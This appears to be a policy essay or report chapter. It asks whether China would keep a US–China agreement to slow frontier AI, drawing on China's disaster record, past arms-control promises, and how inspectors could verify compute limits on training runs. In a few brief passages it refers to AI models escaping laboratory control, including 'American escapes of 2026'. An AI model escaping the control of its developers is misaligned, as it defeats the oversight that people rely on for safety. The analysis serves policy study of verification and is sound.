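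Kahl's proposal falls between these extremes. He suggests that the United States and China promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Both have good reason to fear such interference, because a government that lost contact with its nuclear forces might assume an attack had begun. But American nuclear forces rely partly on satellites for warnings and orders, and the PLA wants AI that can counter American systems in space. Unlike the promise Xi made in Lima, this one would probably require the PLA to give up something it is trying to buy, so China's answer would be much stronger evidence of how willing it is to limit military AI.

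## Do authoritarian governments disregard harm to their citizens?

Many people who doubt that China would slow down for safety have its system of government in mind more than weapons. They reason that a party that let tens of millions of its own people starve will not give up an advantage over America to spare the public an AI disaster. In 2023 Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security, made a similar argument in detail, though they blamed secrecy and ambition more than cruelty.

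### Why Drexel and Kelley expected an accident

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Drexel and Kelley, 2023) opens with Chernobyl. The superpowers worried about nuclear war, but the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War came from a badly designed reactor, operator errors and a bungled Soviet response. Drexel and Kelley feared similar disasters with AI, such as trading systems crashing a market or a cyberattack spreading far beyond its target, as Russia's NotPetya attack on Ukraine did in 2017. They thought the danger was "most severe in China".

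Drexel and Kelley put much of the blame on censorship. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed and burned in Ohio in February 2023, state legislators worked on new safety rules. In China the party suppresses such news, so people don't learn how often things go wrong and can't press for change. They called the result "disaster amnesia". They thought it helped explain a 2022 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

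Censorship keeps the public ignorant, but Drexel and Kelley thought Chinese leaders often lack information too. Officials who report bad news risk their jobs, so they hide a problem until it becomes a disaster. China is also trying to overtake the United States in AI, which adds to the danger because challengers usually accept bigger risks than front-runners.

The two authors anticipated the objection that China regulates AI more than America does. They answered that much of this regulation exists to keep companies obedient and competitive. China's technical lag did not reassure them either, because its companies could copy American models and remove the safeguards.

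In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Drexel said nobody should expect China to keep to safety norms without "really solid verification". Kelley wondered whether China's support for international standards was "all for show". She also noted that Chinese authorities had harassed and detained doctors and journalists who warned about COVID-19, which gives a Chinese engineer good reason to keep quiet about a dangerous model.

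Parts of this argument have little to do with authoritarian rule. Ipsos found that enthusiasm for AI was nearly as high in India as in China, at 71 percent in India, although India has competitive elections and a much freer press. People in fast-growing economies may simply have had better experiences of new technology. Any country can also be the challenger in a race with a rival. NASA was hurrying to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon in 1967 when a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test.

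### Checking the cases

Drexel and Kelley relied on a list of Chinese disasters. Some of their figures hold up better than others.

| Case | Drexel and Kelley's figure | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward famine, 1959–61 | About 30 million people starved | Scholars' estimates run from roughly 15 million to 45 million |
| Contaminated blood, 1990s | At least 1 million people contracted HIV | China's health ministry and UN agencies estimated in 2005 that about 69,000 people then living with HIV had got it this way |
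| SARS, 2002–03 | More than 8,000 cases and 774 deaths, after a four-month cover-up | The World Health Organization's worldwide totals agree |
| COVID-19 | 7 million people left Wuhan before 20 January 2020 | Wuhan's mayor said 5 million left before the lockdown of 23 January |
| Nuclear tests, 1964–96 | Nearly 200,000 premature deaths | The number comes from one physicist's model |

The HIV figure looks too high, but the official estimate may be too low because officials obstructed testing in the affected villages. Drexel and Kelley wrote that many of the officials who suppressed the evidence were promoted. The authorities later put Gao Yaojie, a doctor who had exposed the scandal, under house arrest.

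SARS and COVID-19 are the best modern evidence that officials hide bad news. In April 2003 the authorities admitted to only 37 SARS cases in Beijing. After a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that the real number was much higher, the government sacked the health minister and the city's mayor and raised the count to 339. It also built a system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to the national authorities. When COVID-19 appeared in December 2019, local health officials in Wuhan kept cases out of that system.

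Like local officials, the central government hid the danger. The Associated Press obtained internal documents showing that on 14 January 2020 the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. Although Beijing knew the outbreak was serious, it waited six more days to tell the public that the virus was spreading between people.

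The figure for nuclear tests is much weaker. It comes from Jun Takada, a Japanese physicist who studied China's test site at Lop Nur in Xinjiang without being able to enter the country. He modelled the fallout from Soviet records of the explosions and winds and from radiation measured across the border in Kazakhstan, and combined this with Xinjiang's population density. Scientific American's *Did China's Nuclear Tests Kill Thousands and Doom Future Generations?* reported his result as 194,000 deaths from acute radiation exposure. UPI (2009) reported it as 190,000 possible deaths from diseases linked to radiation. These claims are very different because acute radiation sickness usually kills within weeks or months. That many acute deaths would have emptied whole towns, whereas the same number of cancers over several decades might escape notice.

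The available measurements suggest much lower doses, at least in cities. *Summary of Health and Environmental Impacts of Nuclear Testing* (Makhijani and Ruff, 2022) cites an average of 0.18 milligrays outdoors in urban areas 400 to 800 kilometres downwind. Without treatment, a dose of around 4,000 milligrays kills about half the people who receive it. Herders nearer the site may have received far more than people in cities, because they spent their days outdoors and drank melted snow and a lot of milk. Nobody had investigated some of the groups most likely to be at risk.

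Bu, Ni and colleagues (2015), in *Pu isotopes in soils collected downwind from Lop Nor*, found that more than 40 percent of the plutonium in most of their soil samples from one downwind region came from Chinese tests. This is good evidence of contamination but little help in estimating deaths. China has published no official health study, and Enver Tohti, a doctor from Xinjiang, told Scientific American that superiors warned doctors not to research the subject. So Takada's number is unreliable, but Drexel and Kelley are right about the secrecy.

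Democratic governments exposed their citizens to fallout too. Kutchesfahani (2020) cites an estimate that American tests caused more than 340,000 excess deaths in the United States between 1951 and 1973. World BEYOND War's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* attributes the estimate to the economist Keith Meyers and gives an upper figure of 690,000. An earlier US government study estimated only about 11,000 extra cancer deaths, so the American toll is also very uncertain. France conducted 41 atmospheric tests in Polynesia. Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed (2021) estimated that about 110,000 people there could have received doses above the threshold France uses for compensation.

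The US and China differed more in how they responded afterwards. The US Congress created a compensation fund in 1990, and more than 36,000 people had claimed from it by 2020. By 2008 China was paying undisclosed subsidies to some people who had taken part in its tests, but Tohti was still asking for help for civilians who had lived nearby.

Britain also had a contaminated-blood disaster. From the 1970s to the early 1990s, its health service infected more than 30,000 people with HIV or hepatitis C through blood and blood products, and about 3,000 of them died. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that successive governments had hidden the truth. Democracy did not prevent the cover-up, but after decades the victims got the inquiry and compensation.

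### What comparisons between governments find

Judging whether a country's system of government caused its disasters requires a comparison with other systems. The economist Amartya Sen made the most famous one, observing that no functioning democracy has ever suffered a famine. He contrasted India, which has avoided major famine since independence in 1947, with China under Mao. Hungry Indians could vote, and newspapers could report food shortages. In China, local officials exaggerated harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the policy. Sen later quoted Mao's 1962 admission that without democracy "you have no understanding of what is happening down below".

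Although some researchers dispute how absolute Sen's rule is, the contrast between India and China is hard to dismiss. But Sen's work also makes it hard to call the Chinese government simply indifferent. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze found that India's death rate in ordinary years was so much higher than China's that the difference added up to as many deaths as China's famine about every eight years. India's free press was good at exposing sudden catastrophes but much worse at drawing attention to chronic hunger and disease. China's government did more than India's to provide basic health care.

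*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn 2005) compares 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (Tol 2021) reports that earlier research found similar benefits from democracy and good government, and adds that countries with larger public sectors prevent more harm. Many autocracies are poor and badly run, so their average record is a misleading guide to China, which has a wealthier and more capable state.

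Leaders' political survival differs more sharply between democracies and other countries. Probe International's *Dictators and disasters* (2010) reports that, from 1976 to 2007, 40 percent of democracies changed their leader in any two-year period, but 91 percent did so after a major earthquake. In other countries the rate rose only from 22 to 24 percent, although protests nearly doubled in both groups. These percentages are rough because major earthquakes are rare, but they suggest that people under authoritarian rule get just as angry but can seldom remove the person responsible.

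War deaths follow a similar pattern. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2010), in *Bear Any Burden?*, found that highly democratic states lost significantly fewer soldiers and civilians in interstate wars from 1900 to 2005. They argued that democratic leaders try harder to limit losses because they must answer to voters, and that they do so by building stronger forces, joining powerful coalitions, choosing tactics that risk fewer lives and fighting away from home.

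Whether soldiers are volunteers or conscripts also matters. Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011) found that volunteer armies suffer far fewer casualties than conscript ones, and that democracies' volunteer armies suffer especially few. Russia's war in Ukraine broadly fits these findings. By mid-2025 Western governments estimated that more than a million Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded, and Putin was still in power. But even he seems to have limits. Hundreds of thousands of men left Russia after he announced a partial mobilisation in September 2022, and he has since relied heavily on large payments to recruits.

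This does not mean that democracies care more about human life in general. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, counted the civilians that states killed in interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. Democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000. Voters apparently give leaders a reason to protect them, but much less reason to protect foreigners. A Chinese official could therefore accept Valentino and colleagues' findings and still doubt that Washington would restrain its AI to protect Chinese people.

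### Safer mines and hidden accidents

*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, 2017) tests how Chinese officials respond when Beijing tells them to save lives. In 2004 the central government began setting each province annual limits, called "death ceilings", on various kinds of accidental deaths. Officials who exceeded a ceiling could be denied promotion.

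Many more provinces reported death totals just below their ceilings than just above them. The two should have been about equally common if officials had reported honestly and had no fine control over the number of accidents, so the gap suggests that officials manipulated the counts. But reported deaths also fell more in provinces that tied promotion to safety. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone designing such incentives should expect inspectors both to improve safety and to manipulate the measures used to judge them.

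Coal mining shows how large the real improvement could be. The official death toll fell from 6,995 in 2002 to 333 in 2018, while output more than doubled. Mine owners and local officials did hide some accidents. When an explosion killed 35 people in Hebei province shortly before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they concealed it for nearly three months, partly by paying journalists to keep quiet. But concealment could explain the whole national decline only if officials were hiding more than 6,000 additional deaths a year by 2018. A better explanation is that the government closed thousands of small, dangerous mines and modernised others, even though the closures reduced local employment and revenue. Chinese mines still remained more dangerous per tonne of coal than American ones.

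Air safety improved too. After two crashes killed more than 200 people in 2002, regulators tightened supervision and worked closely with American officials and manufacturers. Officials and wealthy people fly, so concern for their own safety may have helped motivate the improvement. Chinese airlines then had no fatal crashes from August 2010 until March 2022, when a China Eastern airliner crashed into a hillside, killing all 132 people on board. The regulator still refused in 2025 to release its findings on that crash, saying that disclosure might endanger national security and social stability.

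Drexel and Kelley are least convincing about the high-speed rail collision near Wenzhou in 2011, which killed 40 people. They wrote that the promised reforms had "limited impacts on public safety" and that the wreckage was still underground. Workers did bury part of the train, but the authorities had it dug up within days after an outcry online. The government then stopped approving new railway projects for a time and cut the top speed of its fastest trains from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour, a limit it kept until 2017. China has since built by far the world's largest high-speed network, with very few passenger deaths. Beijing held back a technology it was proud of, and did so again after the Xiaomi crash.

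Beijing also responded to smog better than "amnesia" would suggest. After severe pollution in northern cities in 2013, it restricted coal burning and factory emissions, and average particulate pollution fell by about 40 percent by 2020. But in 2015, during the cleanup, censors removed *Under the Dome*, an independent documentary about the smog and its causes, after it had attracted more than 100 million views in a few days.

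China's response to COVID-19 makes it even harder to describe the government as indifferent to harm. For almost three years it accepted heavy economic losses to contain the virus, and reported deaths stayed far below those in the United States, where more than a million people died. The lockdowns also caused great suffering. After protests in many cities in November 2022, the government responded to public anger by abandoning most restrictions within two weeks, but it had made little preparation, and many elderly people had not had enough vaccine doses. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023), writing in JAMA Network Open, estimated that there were 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 or over in the next two months. In mid-January 2023 the government had reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals, a count that concealed most of the deaths.

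### Indifference, ignorance and impunity

A government may fail to protect people because it doesn't care about them, because it doesn't know what is happening to them, or because nobody can hold it accountable for the harm. An AI agreement would face different problems in each case.

If the Chinese Communist Party were indifferent to harm to its citizens, asking it to slow down for their sake would be useless. But it could still act to protect itself, and an uncontrolled AI could threaten its rule. Mao remarked in 1957 that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity but would leave the other half socialist. Yet when China tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept a far smaller arsenal than the superpowers. Poverty and technical limits help explain the small arsenal. Still, Mao was not reckless with the weapons he had, even though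 he had spoken casually about mass death.

If China's leaders are indifferent to harm to their citizens, they should be willing to bargain over dangers that also threaten them, such as runaway systems or AI that helps terrorists make a virus, but offer little on harms that fall only on the public, such as job losses or surveillance. The improvements in mine safety and air quality make complete indifference unlikely. But the government's concern clearly has limits. In Xinjiang it detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities, whom it treated as a threat to its control. Its efforts to protect citizens may also come more from fear of unrest than from compassion. For an agreement, the leaders' motive matters less than whether their concern lasts, and fear of unrest would give them little reason to act on an AI danger the public hadn't noticed.

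Even a Chinese leader who signed an agreement sincerely might not learn that a laboratory had broken it. Managers might describe an escaped model as a software fault, and a provincial government that had invested in the company might pass on only good news. Washington could then be waiting for a warning through the new incident channel while Beijing didn't know there was anything to report. Similarly, a 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor revealed weaknesses in the design also used at Chernobyl, but Soviet authorities did not properly warn Chernobyl's operators before the disaster there.

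Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make authoritarian leaders even less well informed. Democratic leaders learn about their mistakes, however imperfectly, from elections, protests and a free press. An authoritarian leader who suppresses these might hope to replace them with software trained on huge amounts of data about citizens. But people who know the state is watching hide what they think, and censors delete complaints before the software can learn from them. The software's output then reflects the party's assumptions but looks objective, so the leader becomes more confident without becoming better informed. The same could happen with AI safety if Beijing used software to assess risks based on reports from which laboratories had already removed bad news.

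No Chinese counterpart to the American escapes of 2026 is known, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, because bad news may stay hidden.

Chinese leaders have other ways to learn about the general danger. They can read what American companies publish, and their own experts discuss it more openly than Drexel and Kelley's account of censorship suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw growing evidence of "a significant shift" in how Chinese scientists and officials viewed AI safety. In a Global Times (2026) opinion piece, an analyst at a state think tank warned of a possible "Chernobyl moment" for AI. He wanted developers of the most capable models to publish standard safety reports, and he proposed outside evaluations and spot checks by regulators. The party evidently allows people to discuss AI disasters in the abstract, but it may be less tolerant of someone who reports a real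 one at a favoured Chinese company.

Impunity is the hardest of the three to fix from inside China. Even well-informed leaders who cared about the danger could break an agreement without worrying that voters would remove them. Other countries would therefore need some way to penalize a breach, as well as the solid verification that Drexel asked for.

Accountability doesn't always encourage caution, though. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) found that American voters reward politicians for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Slowing AI is a kind of preparedness, and a president who prevented a disaster this way would have nothing visible to show for it. Opponents could also blame the slowdown for any Chinese advance. Xi has less to fear from opponents, so he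 might find it easier than an American president to accept the downsides of slowing down.

The evidence that leaders didn't know about harm is stronger than the evidence that they didn't care, since officials hid bad news in the famine, in both epidemics and under the death ceilings. Negotiators could address this by asking both countries to let laboratory staff report serious incidents to a national body and an outside evaluator at the same time, with protection from retaliation. That protection would matter more than the technology, because China's reporting system for infectious diseases failed when local officials could still discourage people from using it. Beijing has its own reason to want such a system, since it also needs to know if one of its laboratories has lost control of a model. But it would have to let foreigners or independent experts hear bad news before the party had decided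 what to say about it.

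## Have rivals kept such promises, and could a breach be seen?

Better incident reporting would help an honest government learn what its laboratories were doing, but it would not stop a government that had decided to cheat. The great powers have promised each other restraint before, over germ weapons, missiles, nuclear tests and hacking, and have kept some of those promises but broken others.

### The Soviet germ weapons

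The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, having concluded that a country with nuclear weapons had little need for one. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then, from about 1973, built a much larger programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

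Cheating was tempting because it carried little risk. The treaty has no inspectors, and a plant that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped.

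In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the real scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Tens of thousands of people had worked in the programme, but it took about 16 years before a senior insider exposed it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

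The United States seems to have kept its treaty promise not to build germ weapons. But in the late 1990s, its agencies secretly built a small germ plant and copied a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. Some officials doubted that the treaty allowed this. In 2001 the US government also rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets. AI companies would probably raise the same objection to foreign inspectors.

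### Missiles that satellites could count

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and to limit their missile defences. Each had a reason to cheat, since a country with enough extra missiles and good enough defences might hope to win a nuclear war. Each checked on the other by satellite, since missile silos take years to dig and are easy to see from orbit. Both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them.

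Negotiators limited launchers largely because satellites could count them. Satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, so both countries fitted more to each one, and their arsenals grew through the 1970s without either breaking the freeze. A limit on AI chips would leave a similar gap, because a developer can get more out of the same chips by improving the software.

In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar tracked objects in space. It admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down.

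Later treaties added inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. New START, signed in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Both countries met the limits on time in 2018.

Inspection can also clear a country wrongly accused of cheating. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. According to an article collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the US Senate had still not approved it under President Reagan, amid arguments over whether the Soviets were cheating. American analysts had overestimated some Soviet explosions because the rock in Nevada muffles shock waves more than the rock at the main Soviet test site does. In 1988 each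 country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the Senate approved the treaty in 1990.

These arrangements weakened when relations worsened. Inspections under the 1987 treaty ended in 2001, and Russia later tested a cruise missile that the United States and its NATO allies said the treaty banned. The United States believed the tests had begun around 2008 but did not make the accusation publicly until 2014. It left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the breach. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them after invading Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026. *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests* (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026) reported that month that the United States and Russia both saw a need to start new talks quickly.

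The United States has more often left agreements openly than broken them in secret. It left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 after giving six months' notice. In 2018 it abandoned the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation planes over one another. *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, accused the first Trump administration of "dismantling the last vestiges" of American commitments to arms control. An open withdrawal warns the other side, but these exits give Chinese officials good reason to worry that the next president might abandon an agreement.

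### China's halt to nuclear testing

China held its last acknowledged nuclear test on 29 July 1996, announced it would stop testing from the next day, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. Weitz, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, describes the testing halts that most nuclear powers have observed since then as informal and unilateral, but reciprocal.

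China gave something up by halting nuclear tests. It had tested 45 times, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, while the United States had tested more than 1,000 times. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think further secret tests would probably help Chinese designers, for instance by letting them make warheads small enough to fit several on one missile. But China had just finished a series of tests, and the halt also bound rivals with better laboratories.

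A network of more than 300 stations monitors for nuclear explosions. It can identify tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs it. Seismologists can detect much smaller tests at some known sites by comparing new signals with old ones. The test-ban treaty also provides for inspectors, but they cannot start work until nine more countries ratify it, including the United States and China.

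Nobody has found evidence of a large Chinese nuclear test since 1996, so the dispute is about a small one. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms-control official, accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur in Xinjiang and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. The alleged 2020 explosion was equivalent to 10 tons of TNT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). DiNanno said China had muffled its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity.

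The public evidence cannot settle the matter. CTBTO recorded two tremors 12 seconds apart, but they were far too weak for it to judge their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could fit an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could not "confirm or refute" the charge. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one group of tunnels taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but the site is large and the test could have taken place elsewhere. No other government had confirmed the charge as of February, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM.

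It is also unclear how useful such a test would have been. Liang cites an American scientific review which found that decoupling in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller than it is. If the explosion looked like 10 tons, it could really have been 200 to 400 tons. Below 100 tons, a test mainly helps engineers check a weapon's safety or develop simple low-yield devices. Above that, it can help them improve their designs and try out compact weapons. The same faint signal could therefore come from an earthquake, a minor experiment or a useful weapons test. Rodgers and Bermudez also raise the possibility of an accident, since several American safety experiments in the 1950s produced unintended nuclear explosions.

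China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests. Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. China Daily's *Holding the line* (July 2026) described China's testing halt as 30 years of unbroken restraint.

Both governments have made the dispute harder to resolve. In October 2026 the American mission to the United Nations dismissed the test ban as "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The treaty would send in inspectors, but neither the United States nor China has ratified it. American officials also say China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. The two governments have talked quietly, and CNN reported that they had discussed visits to each other's sites, but Chinese officials told the Arms Control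 Association that China had not proposed any. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to get better at detecting small tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

China has kept the part of its promise that others could check, and nobody outside a few governments can say whether it kept the rest. It made no such promise about the size of its arsenal, which is growing quickly. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News in November that China had offered to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. If Trump's account is right, China wants a limit that closes the gap with the United States. That kind of limit would also suit China best in AI.

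### The pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Cheating was tempting, because a stolen design can save years of research and a government can blame freelance criminals. The pledge provided for no inspectors, so American intelligence agencies and the security companies that investigate hacks had to check whether it was being kept.

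The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the drop began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused all of it.

American pressure is one possible cause of the fall in Chinese hacking. Washington charged five PLA officers with hacking in May 2014 and was preparing sanctions shortly before Xi's visit. Xi also had his own reasons to stop officers from stealing secrets for private profit, since he was reorganising the PLA and fighting corruption. Some of the fall may not have been real, since Chinese hackers were getting stealthier and the security companies could count only the break-ins they noticed.

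Within weeks of the pledge, another security company, CrowdStrike, reported new attempts to hack American technology and drug companies. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November 2018 that China was clearly violating the agreement, but that the number of attacks had fallen dramatically since it was made. The next month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and using that access to break into those firms. China denied the accusations.

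This case gives some support to the view that restraint requires pressure, since China made its promise and improved its conduct somewhat just after a credible threat of sanctions. It also shows how such a promise can weaken. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to lose from being accused of cheating.

### Why some promises held

| Promise | Chance of detecting a breach | Military or economic value of cheating | Did restraint suit the signatory anyway? | Result |
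|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: no germ weapons | Low | Low in American eyes | Yes | Apparently kept |
| Soviet Union: no germ weapons | Low | High in Soviet eyes | No | Broken on a huge scale |
| Both: limits on missile launchers | High | Modest, as both had plenty | Largely | Mostly kept |
| Russia: no intermediate-range missiles | Lower after inspections ended | High | Less and less | Broken, according to NATO |
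| China: no nuclear tests | High for large tests, low for tiny ones | Depends on size | Largely, in 1996 | No known large test, one disputed small one |
| China: no commercial hacking | Fair, but often late | High | Partly | Fewer break-ins, then new accusations |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison. Both countries signed the same treaty and neither faced inspections, but the one that had already decided it didn't want germ weapons seems to have kept its word. When nobody can check compliance, a promise depends on the signatory's own reasons for keeping it. That is probably also true of the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

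Detection made the most difference where cheating would have brought some advantage but not a decisive one. It didn't keep the pledge on hacking from failing, because by 2018 getting caught did China little harm. Six cases are too few to separate these causes cleanly. They may also mislead, because a perfectly hidden breach would appear in the table as a promise kept.

A slowdown in frontier AI would probably be one of the hard cases. Both governments think AI has great military value, and it is doubtful whether Chinese leaders would want to slow down for their own sake. An agreement would therefore depend heavily on whether each country could see what the other was doing.

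### How inspectors would find a large training run

If the two governments agreed to limit the number of calculations anyone could use to train a model, inspectors would need to know where the AI chips were and what they were computing.

New chips are the easiest to track. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of these chips, and three companies make the fast memory the chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) therefore argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Governments have not set up such a register. China's own chip factories would also have to admit inspectors, or Huawei's chips would not be counted.

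Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. An honest declaration would be especially difficult for China, because Beijing may not know where every smuggled chip is, and declaring them would reveal the smuggling.

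Satellite images can help find AI data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which is conspicuous on such a small building. An automated classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. Electricity records could also help, because chips training an AI model use power almost evenly day and night. Inspectors would need the local power company's help to get those records. They would also have to visit some sites to be sure, because cryptocurrency mines also use power almost evenly.

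Once inspectors knew of a data centre, they would have to check its work without stealing the model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe several methods, which could fit together like this:

1. The developer declares a training run, including its code, its data and the number of chips, and keeps encrypted copies of the model from various points along the way.
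2. Power meters, or devices that record the data passing between chips, provide an independent estimate of how much work the chips did.
3. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random and repeat them on a small group of computers that both countries trust. The results should match the developer's copies.
4. Inspectors add up the declared work. If it accounts for only 70 percent of what the chips did, the developer has to explain the other 30 percent.

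A developer who declared a harmless run while training a forbidden model would have to fake both the copies and the power readings. Reporting features built into the chips could make this even harder. Some chips already have related features, such as a start-up check that nobody has altered the software, but companies added them to keep out hackers. Convincing a rival government is much harder, because Beijing would suspect an American chip designer of leaving a back door, and Washington would suspect the Chinese owner of tampering.

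These devices were mostly still proposals in 2025. Baker and colleagues expected states to be able to get around both the chip features and the external devices until engineers made substantial progress. They thought interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that the success of these methods would depend on how many people knew of a breach and how loyal those people were. The Soviet germ programme is a discouraging example, and a secret AI project might need a few hundred people instead of that programme's tens of thousands. However, the AI project's engineers would have better ways to smuggle out evidence than Pasechnik did.

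Researchers have proposed many other verification measures. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight sets of proposals, say that Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* contains up to a hundred. They found that most of the effort had gone into monitoring known chips and less into finding hidden ones.

### What they would miss

Smaller hidden data centres are much harder to find. Clymer's classifier missed all four sites below 10 megawatts in its sample. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. A state that tried hard to hide a larger site might also succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

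How much this matters depends on the training limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations in the proposals compared. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second when training a model. At that rate per chip, a secret site would reach each limit in the following times.

| Ceiling | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
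| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

The lowest ceiling, which Scher and colleagues proposed, is the safest if everyone obeys it, but a cheat could exceed it in a month with equipment that looks ordinary from above. Exceeding the highest ceiling in a useful time would take something like a 100,000-chip site, which inspectors would be much more likely to detect. But that ceiling would permit far more powerful models.

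Better algorithms would make cheating easier every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in a little over two years, and AI that does AI research could shorten that time. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power, which would bring forbidden projects closer to being too small for inspectors to find.

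Rivals could try to restrict AI research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of checks, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. Some of these would be very intrusive, and a researcher could still keep a good idea secret until the agreement ends. Research is the part of AI most like germ weapons, because forbidden and permitted work look alike and neither needs much equipment.

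A cheater could also spread a training run over many small sites. Chips that train a model together normally exchange huge amounts of data, so companies put them in one place, but researchers are finding methods that need less data exchange. If these methods work well enough, inspectors will no longer be able to tell how large a run is by counting the chips at each site, and will have to rely more on the register of chips.

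None of this would reveal military use of an existing model, which involves no new training and may need only a few chips. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. Inspectors might be able to check a ban on training a large new military model, but a ban on using an existing model to plan attacks would be closer to an unverified promise.

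### How long a breach could stay hidden

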